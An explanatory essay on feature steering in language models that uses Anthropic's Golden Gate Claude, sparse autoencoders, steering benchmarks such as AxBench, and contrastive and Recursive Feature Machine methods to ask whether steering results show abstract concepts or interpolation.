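# Does steering single features in language models show abstraction or interpolation?

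## What a feature is, and the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by changing the numbers inside it while it runs. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that appears when the model reads about a recognisable thing, such as a city or a bug in a computer program. Researchers find a feature, strengthen or weaken it, and compare the output with what the model would otherwise have written. In the best-known case, from May 2024, the AI company Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge in almost every answer. Some people take results like this as evidence that language models have formed abstract concepts. Others think a very flexible interpolation of the training text would produce the same behaviour.

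The most widely repeated example is Claude's answer to the question "what is your physical form?" Claude normally answers that it has none because it is an AI model. With the feature turned up, Anthropic reported, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". For 24 hours that week, the public could talk to the altered model, called Golden Gate Claude. In Anthropic's account of the demo, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison asked it for pelican names. In *Golden Gate Claude*, he quotes its first suggestion, "Golden Gate", which it said would suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

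The effect was less uniform than these examples suggest. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a transcript posted by the user riceissa (2024), the model says that it is Claude, an AI without a physical form, and adds in the same answer that the bridge particularly fascinates it. The user then proposes a game in which it must not mention the bridge or San Francisco. It agrees but breaks the rule, admits that it has lost, and then breaks the rule again. This is one conversation, but it suggests that most of the model was still working, because it could understand the rules of the game and sometimes notice that it had broken them.

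### What Anthropic changed

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted about 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature was strongest on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. They clamped it, meaning that they fixed its strength at a chosen value, at every position in every input. The value they chose was ten times the highest the feature had reached on the autoencoder's training data.

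A system prompt is extra text that the model reads before the user's question, and it could tell Claude to pretend to be a bridge. Fine-tuning is further training that alters the model's weights, the numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Clamping changes neither the text nor the weights. Anthropic called it "a precise, surgical change", which fits the location of the change better than its size, since ten times the feature's observed maximum is well outside anything the model produces in ordinary use.

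Templeton and colleagues identified the bridge feature by looking at the text on which it was strong. Nearly all of the strongest examples refer to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The feature was also the strongest one, on average, across the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to pictures of the bridge even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The researchers chose the label from this evidence alone and then clamped the feature in conversations where it would normally have been off, so the steering experiment could have shown that the label was wrong.

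### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96). The list that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The second part, called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

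$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the halfway sum, after attention has added its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

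The additive design makes steering possible. Whatever enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. If researchers add a list of numbers at the middle layer, every later layer receives it as part of its input and processes it just as it would if an earlier layer had added it.

Training consists mostly of next-token prediction. Developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. They then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant, and Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned Claude. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", for instance, but nobody would call that a concept of Obama. A deep model trained the same way has far more room to form concepts, if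 they help it predict, but the training objective rewards good predictions however the model arrives at them.

### Concepts as directions

An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

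$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly that concept is present for the input $x$. If this is right, researchers can measure a concept by checking how far the activation extends along its direction, and strengthen it by adding more of $\phi_i$, which is how Golden Gate Claude works.

The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". These regularities are real but inconsistent. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on an early test of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

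They also describe a case where the answer depended on how researchers framed the concept. A small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello seemed not to represent the board linearly, because a linear readout could tell black discs from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers tested instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did have linear directions for the board, but they represented which player owned a disc rather than its color.

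Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that models represent some features this way. The strong version is probably false, since some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including the bridge feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

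### Why single neurons were hard to read

Finding a direction would be much easier if each concept had its own neuron (a single unit of the network). Some neurons do behave like that, but most in language models seem not to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. We can tell little about what the model is processing from knowing that one of them is active.

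*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little, which the paper calls superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is on, the features that overlap with it look slightly on too. If each feature is rare, though, few are on at once, and the network can filter out the small errors.

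They demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With two dimensions and five features that were usually on, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When they made the features rare, the network stored more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. In a network like that, each neuron helps represent several features, which would explain the odd mixture of citations and Korean. It would also explain why it might be sensible to look for a dictionary of 34 million features in a model with far fewer dimensions.

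Whether large language models use superposition remains open. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still called superposition a hypothesis in November 2026. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model with one on-off neuron must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct token. If the neuron responds to one situation only, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it responds to two unrelated situations, the error falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Steering requires only a direction that has the right effect, so it can work even if the superposition hypothesis is false.

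### Abstraction and interpolation

"Abstraction" and "interpolation" each have several meanings in the literature. Here, abstraction means a representation that stays the same across different instances of a concept and that the model uses in new cases.

The first half of that definition is fairly easy to measure. *How are linear representations learned?*, a 2026 paper, takes pairs like "moon" and "luna" and checks whether the step from the English word's activation to the Spanish word's points the same way for every pair. Perfect agreement would score 1 and unrelated steps about 0. Across 18 concepts in Google's Gemma 4, the average in the final layer was 0.207, so the steps were partly aligned but well short of sharing a single direction.

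Whether a representation helps with new instances matters more than whether it stays the same across them. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) makes the point that an abstraction is valuable because what a model learns from one instance should help it with another. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies a similar standard to arithmetic word problems, where the model has to replace the particular quantities with variables, keep the relations between them and apply the result to new numbers. A representation could stay the same across instances and still fail this kind of test.

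Interpolation means producing an output for a new input by blending what the model learned from similar training cases. Under a stricter mathematical definition, a new point counts as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of the training points, $x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero et al., 2021) showed that in spaces of many dimensions, a new point almost never meets this condition unless the amount of data grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

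That is only weak evidence against the interpolation reading. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test points do meet the condition in the last hidden layer of typical networks, and that closeness to the training data predicts accuracy better than the condition does. The looser definition, based on similarity, is therefore more useful, though it doesn't specify what "similar" means. Two inputs with no words in common may be close together inside the model.

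### Why the bridge demonstration fits both

If the model has an abstract representation of the bridge that it uses whenever the bridge is relevant, fixing that representation at a very high strength would make the model treat the bridge as relevant everywhere. It would then work the bridge into spending advice, a love story and a description of itself.

Now suppose the model only blends. Its training text must contain many passages about the bridge, and the activations on those passages share a direction. Adding that direction shifts the activation for a question about pelicans towards the region where the model learned to continue with fog, orange paint and suspension cables. The output is then a mixture of pelican text and bridge text, and Willison's pelican, with its beautiful cables, looks like one. But a model with a concept of the bridge might well write the same sentence if it were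 forced to apply that concept to a bird at ten times the feature's usual maximum. We would expect the model to talk about the bridge on either reading, so the fact that it did is weak evidence for both.

The demonstration shows that the feature's direction affects what the model writes, which rules out the possibility that the feature merely accompanies text about the bridge. In its public summary, Anthropic made the stronger claim that features of this kind are probably part of how the model itself represents the world. Templeton and colleagues are more careful in the paper's abstract, where they say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture the model's own computations.

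What a feature responds to, what amplifying it does and what the whole model can do are separate questions. For the bridge feature, the first question is whether it tracks the bridge or the words that usually surround it. If it tracks the bridge, it should turn on for a description that never names the bridge and stay off for a restaurant called Golden Gate. Examples on which the feature is strong can't settle this, because they leave out the passages about the bridge on which it stayed off. Templeton and colleagues found such misses harder to measure.

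Clamping a feature to a high value shows what the later layers do with an extreme input, but not whether the model relies on the same direction when someone simply asks it about San Francisco. A more direct test would be to remove the feature during an ordinary answer about the bridge and see what the model loses.

The abstraction and interpolation readings differ most in what they predict for new cases. A model with reusable abstractions should handle problems unlike anything in its training text, provided the same concepts apply, while a model that blends similar cases should do worse as problems become less like that text. Golden Gate Claude doesn't show which of these happens, because its training text from the internet already included a lot about the bridge.

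## How single features are found and amplified

Anthropic's autoencoder learned millions of features, including the bridge feature, without being given a list of concepts to look for. Templeton and colleagues then had to work out what the bridge feature responded to and how strongly to amplify it. Each of these steps involves choices, and a disappointing steering result can come from a bad choice rather than from the model itself.

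### The sparse autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the input from that list. A sparse autoencoder uses a longer list, but only a few entries can be nonzero at once. The intuition in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) is that a large body of text covers many concepts, while a single sentence usually contains only a few.

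The encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$ from the activation $h$:

$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned list of weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. It takes the decoder direction $d_i$ of every feature that is on, multiplies it by the feature's strength, and adds up the results along with a fixed offset:

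$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \|d_i\|$$

The reconstruction loss, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The factor $\|d_i\|$ is the length of the decoder direction. Without it, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

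Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders this way, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each of them, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 12 million features were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the other 65% never were.

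Templeton and colleagues call the loss a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can interpret. The loss doesn't measure meaning directly, and they have no ground truth to check the features against. The dictionary also partly reflects which topics are common in its training text. In examples that Peng and colleagues collected, an autoencoder trained on news headlines learned a feature for economic inequality, and one trained on speeches in the US Congress learned a feature for North Dakota and its communities. We should therefore be careful about reading a dictionary as an inventory of the model's own concepts.

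### TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty in the formula above has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one decoder direction of length 1, at distance $a$ from the origin. The correct strength is $a$, but the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the strength even when it has found the right direction. Templeton and colleagues think shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

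Two later designs avoid it. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}))$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is the table of encoder weights, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset that the encoder subtracts first. The limit of $K$ features is the same for every token, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term.

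A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. If $v_i$ is the value that the encoder computes before applying any cutoff, then

$$f_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } v_i \ge \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes 0 and a value of 2 stays at 2. The penalty depends only on how many features are on, so understating a feature's strength doesn't reduce the penalty. Most of the benchmark results below come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models that uses this design.

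In all these designs, a feature's encoder weights $w_i$ can differ from its decoder direction $d_i$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* why researchers steer with $d_i$. The encoder only detects the feature, and the best weights for detection may include parts that cancel out other signals. The decoder produces the feature's contribution to the activation, so its direction is the more natural candidate for what the feature represents.

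### From top-activating examples to a label

Newly trained features are numbered but not labeled. To label a feature, researchers run the model on a lot of text, record how strongly the feature activates on each token, and read the examples with the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues used text from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections. They also sampled passages with weaker activations, because a feature that looks perfectly specific in its top 20 examples may be much less specific at lower strengths.

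No one can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most labels. In Peng and colleagues' basic procedure, a model is given passages where the feature is strong and passages where it is weak, and it describes what the strong ones have in common. A second model then tests this label by marking which new passages contain the concept, without access to the feature's strength on them. The label is good if these marks closely match the actual strengths.

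Templeton and colleagues used two variants. In one, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activation strengths on text it had not seen. The predictions were considerably better for the features. In the other, Claude 3 Opus rated how well a feature's label matched text that activated the feature, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). It rated about 1,000 texts for each of four features, including the bridge feature, and found those with the strongest activations highly consistent with the labels.

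These scores measure what a feature responds to. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function in the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore also examine how a feature affects the output, using a technique called the logit lens. It applies the model's last step, which produces the next-token scores, directly to a decoder direction. This gives the tokens that the feature would promote if the layers in between did nothing. The approximation is reasonable for a feature near the end of the model, but it skips most of the computation for an early one.

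### Three ways to amplify a feature

To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error, $e = h - \hat{h}$. They set one feature's strength to a chosen value $c$, rebuild the reconstruction, add the unchanged error back, and pass the result to the next layer. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out:

$$h' = h + (c - f_i(h))\, d_i$$

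Keeping the error matters because, without it, the later layers would lose a lot of information even if nobody changed a feature. Arad and colleagues steer with the reconstruction alone, so their edits combine the effect of the feature with the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

Templeton and colleagues measure $c$ in multiples of the feature's observed maximum and usually try values between −10 and 10. A negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction. At around ±100, the model typically breaks down and may repeat one token indefinitely. Surprisingly, they usually had to go beyond the observed range to get any interesting effect. They suspect that this is because a feature normally activates together with several related ones, so a single feature has to compensate for their absence. If so, clamping produces an unusual activation in which one part of a concept is hugely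 exaggerated and the features that normally accompany it are missing.

A simpler operation adds a multiple of the decoder direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

This needs no encoder, since it ignores how strong the feature already was. The third option multiplies the feature's present strength by a factor $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - 1)\, f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Setting $s = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, which is called ablation. If the feature is off, $f_i(h) = 0$, so scaling has no effect, however large $s$ is. Scaling could make a model say more about the bridge in a conversation about San Francisco, but it couldn't make the model mention the bridge when answering a question about pelicans if the feature was off throughout.

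A small example shows how much these operations differ. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, and the autoencoder has two features and no offset. Feature A has decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 2. Feature B has decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and strength 1. The reconstruction is $2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$, so the error is $(0.4, 0.2)$. Clamping B to 20 gives

$$2(1, 0) + 20(0.6, 0.8) + (0.4, 0.2) = (14.4, 16.2)$$

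The vector's length rises from about 3.2 to 21.7. Adding 5 units of B's direction gives $(6, 5)$, with a length of about 7.8. The table also shows the case where B starts at zero and everything else stays the same, which makes the activation $(2.4, 0.2)$.

| Operation on feature B | B starts at 1 | B starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (2.4, 0.2) |
| Clamp to 20 | (14.4, 16.2) | (14.4, 16.2) |
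| Add 5 units | (6, 5) | (5.4, 4.2) |
| Multiply strength by 5 | (5.4, 4.2) | (2.4, 0.2) |

Clamping gives the same result wherever B starts, which is why it produces such a steady obsession.

Feature A still contributes $(2, 0)$ after the clamp, but that contribution has much less influence because transformers rescale activations before each layer processes them. If the rescaling brought the clamped vector back to its old length, A's contribution would shrink from 2 to about 0.3. The two directions also overlap, so a later layer that detected A by measuring how far the activation extends along $(1, 0)$ would now measure 14.4 instead of 3, even though the clamp didn't change A. Overlaps in real models are mostly far smaller than this one, but there are millions of features to overlap with, so strongly amplifying one can have side effects on many others.

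### Finding a direction from labelled examples

Researchers who already know which concept they want can skip the autoencoder. They write one set of prompts that involve the concept and another set that don't, record the activations at some layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$w = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

The difference-in-means method subtracts a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average activations on another, and the result is called a contrastive vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share and keeps every difference between them, including accidental ones such as longer prompts or a more formal tone in one set.

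Templeton and colleagues compared contrastive vectors with features on seven concepts. Both methods worked about equally well for gender bias and agreement, but only the feature steered the model usefully for the other five, which included sycophancy and errors in code. The comparison was biased towards features because the researchers picked cases in which feature steering had already succeeded and built each contrastive vector from only one or two examples of each kind. They say contrastive methods might do as well or better with more data.

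More elaborate methods can use the same labelled data. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares difference-in-means with principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation), two kinds of regression, and the Recursive Feature Machine, which is the most involved of these methods. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues used the Recursive Feature Machine to steer language models in *Aggregate and conquer* (2025). A version of that work appeared in *Science* in 2026, and UC San Diego gives its title as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

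The method starts with prompts that carry a label of 1 if they involve the concept and 0 if they don't. As few as 64 can be enough. For each layer, it takes the activation at the last token of every prompt and fits a predictor of the label. The predictor works by similarity: its output for a new activation $x$ is a weighted sum over the training activations $z$, in which close ones count for more. To measure closeness, the method first computes a distance $D$ between the two activations:

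$$D^2 = \sum_{a,b} M_{ab}\,(x_a - z_a)(x_b - z_b)$$

Here $x_a$ is the $a$-th number in $x$, and $M_{ab}$ is one entry of a matrix $M$. The closeness is then $e^{-D/L}$, where $L$ sets how quickly it falls off with distance. The matrix $M$ determines which differences between activations matter, and at first it treats all directions alike. After fitting the predictor $\hat{f}$, the method computes its gradient at every training activation, meaning the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. It combines the gradients into a new matrix:

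$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla \hat{f}(x_j)\, \nabla \hat{f}(x_j)^\top$$

This matrix is called the average gradient outer product. The method then refits the predictor using the new matrix, which gives more weight to differences along directions that affect the prediction. After several rounds, it takes the top eigenvector of $M$, the single direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average. To steer, Beaglehole and colleagues use a separate vector for each layer and add a multiple of it at every token in that layer.

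They steered models towards Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and false answers, and they could combine concepts by adding the vectors. How much the Recursive Feature Machine helps depends on the task. On one benchmark for detecting hallucinated answers, using the single best layer of Llama 3.1 8B (an open model from Meta), it was right 91.6% of the time and ordinary logistic regression 92.8%. It did much better than logistic regression on a harder test, which applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations more generally. There it was right 82.0% of the time and logistic regression 71.0%.

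A method that uses labels will find a direction for almost any distinction researchers choose. That direction may be useful, but finding it is weak evidence that the model represents the concept as a unit. A feature from an autoencoder is somewhat stronger evidence because nobody specified it in advance, although the sparsity penalty also shapes which features the autoencoder finds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the autoencoder's dictionary of features with written descriptions. One model describes an activation in words, and another turns the description back into an activation. Editing the description produces a steering vector.

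### How well feature steering controls the output

The first large comparison was discouraging, although Golden Gate Claude had suggested that features would be good controls. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and tried to make two Gemma 2 models work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on some instructions and then tested the best one on others.

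They also measured how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text. The detection score is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method in the comparison by Wu and colleagues | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
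| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a direction trained to detect) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Telling the model to mention the concept worked far better than any feature, and even difference-in-means beat the autoencoder. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe also steered poorly compared with most other methods, despite being one of the best detectors. Knowing what a direction responds to evidently tells us little about what amplifying it will do.

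Peng and colleagues describe a second negative result. On 113 detection tasks, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations, which isn't too surprising because the reconstruction loses information. After these two papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Part of the trouble was the choice of features. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic labels, which they say tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Arad and colleagues argue that researchers had also been choosing features by the wrong criterion. They distinguish input features, which mostly register what is in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Their input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that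 also appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. They then calculate

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is how much this quantity rises when they amplify the feature.

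One example is a feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both.

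The gap in the middle matters because the bridge feature came from a middle layer. Both scores depend on a fixed list of 20 tokens. A feature that changed an answer's topic through many different words could score low on both and still steer well, so these scores may miss the features that matter most for the question of abstraction.

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues kept only the features with an output score of at least 0.1. This filter raised their steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, a factor of about 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, a factor of about 1.2. It presumably also removed the concepts whose features were hard to steer with. The claim that selection makes steering two to three times better overstates its effect, because it compares the filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported, rather than with Arad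 and colleagues' own unfiltered scores. Prompting scored about 1.07 for both layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag that best fit the posts where it was often active, and kept the 50 best pairs after further filtering. On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that had scored around 0.6 on AxBench. They still fell short of prompting overall, but they closed most of the gap on the rating for whether the right concept appeared.

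Jørgensen and Hansen's filtering included a minimum output score, but to their surprise, performance barely changed when they dropped it. For their features, a good match between the concept and what the feature responds to was enough to predict what amplifying the feature would do. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that choosing features for detection didn't help. The most likely explanation is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from a large pool, while Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, even when the dictionary had no good one. If so, some features both respond to a concept and cause the model to write about it, but we can't assume this of a typical feature.

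A public attempt to repeat the original demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B used the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. It steered with a feature from layer 15 of 32 whose top-activating examples were all clearly about the tower. Weak steering had no visible effect, strong steering produced strings like "E E E E", and the narrow useful range between them varied by prompt. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but its response to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" turned into gibberish.

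The best strength was about twice the feature's observed maximum, or half the typical length of an activation in that layer. Ten times the maximum, the setting for Golden Gate Claude, would have been about two and a half times the length of the activation. It is unclear why such strong steering didn't break Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is probably a much larger model, and the bridge feature may have been unusually good. On 400 test prompts, the tuned Eiffel Tower model scored 0.44 overall, compared with 1.67 for a system prompt that told the model to mention the tower. Clamping led to more mentions of the tower than adding did, without making the text less fluent, whereas adding had worked better for the Gemma models in AxBench. Steering eight features across four layers at once helped only slightly.

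### Control and representation

Prompting does best in all of these comparisons, without identifying any direction inside the model. Peng and colleagues point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction. The comparisons therefore test features against a skill the model has practised extensively. Features may still be useful for finding concepts nobody thought to ask about, which is the use Peng and colleagues recommend. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that feature steering is a form of "controlled damage" and doubt that it belongs in products, but they value it as a way to check whether a feature's label is right.

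A direction can also steer a model well even if the model doesn't use it as a concept. ReFT-r1 learns its direction partly by making text about the concept more probable, so it could learn whichever direction does that most easily. Even an autoencoder feature might work mainly by making a few words more likely. The hair feature could be an example, since it made the model repeat "hair" when amplified too much.

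Poor control is equally hard to interpret. The linear probe could tell which passages contained a concept, so information about the concept was present in the activations. Steering may still have worked poorly because later layers read that information along a different direction, or because the layer was too early or too late for steering to have much effect. A feature could represent something quite abstract and still be of little use for controlling the model, while one that controls it very well could represent little more than a list of words. To tell whether a feature is abstract, we would need to know whether it responds and acts consistently across very different instances of a concept, which an average rating over a handful of instructions doesn't measure.

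## The case that steering shows abstraction

The argument for abstraction combines two observations about a single feature. The feature activates when a concept appears in English, in Japanese, in a photograph or in a general discussion. When researchers change the feature's strength, the model's output changes as the concept would lead us to expect. A Japanese sentence and a photograph have nothing in common on the surface, so the simplest explanation seems to be that the model represents the concept itself. Templeton and colleagues hold a version of this view. They call the features in Claude 3 Sonnet "highly abstract", and they think the steering results are compelling evidence that the model uses them as their labels suggest.

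### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, offers a definition that makes this argument easier to test. He proposes that part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

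His example is addition. A part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if removing it stops the network from solving common addition problems. Both conditions are necessary, because a feature that merely accompanies text about sums would meet the first, and a direction that pushes the model towards the word "plus" might seem to meet the second.

Freiesleben doubted that single units of a network meet these conditions. Much of his evidence came from image classifiers. Researchers had matched units to concepts by comparing the region of an image that activated a unit with the region where people saw the concept. Even the best examples overlapped by only 30%, and up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane". Removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He wrote that he would change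 his mind if shown a network whose individual units met both conditions.

His doubts don't directly apply to the features of a sparse autoencoder. A feature is a direction rather than a unit of the original network, and Freiesleben's definition allows a "part" to be a composition of several variables. It also allows a part to consist of many features, which matters for some of the experiments below.

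### What the features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to

Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven more specific ones in the dictionary of 34 million. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all. The lack of a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

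The four features that Claude 3 Opus rated against their labels were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues picked these because their meanings were straightforward, so they aren't a representative sample. Even these matched their labels less well as their activations weakened. The transit feature is strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and weakly active on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The weak activation could come from a very general idea of passing through something or just from the word "through". Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline, including that a feature's strength represents the model's confidence and that the autoencoder fails to separate features cleanly.

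The responses to images are probably the most impressive part of this evidence. The autoencoder was not trained on images, so the bridge feature can respond to a photograph of the bridge only because Claude itself produces similar activations for the photograph and the text. Features for less concrete concepts also respond to images. A feature for security vulnerabilities in code was active on images of people bypassing security measures. A feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive concealed inside.

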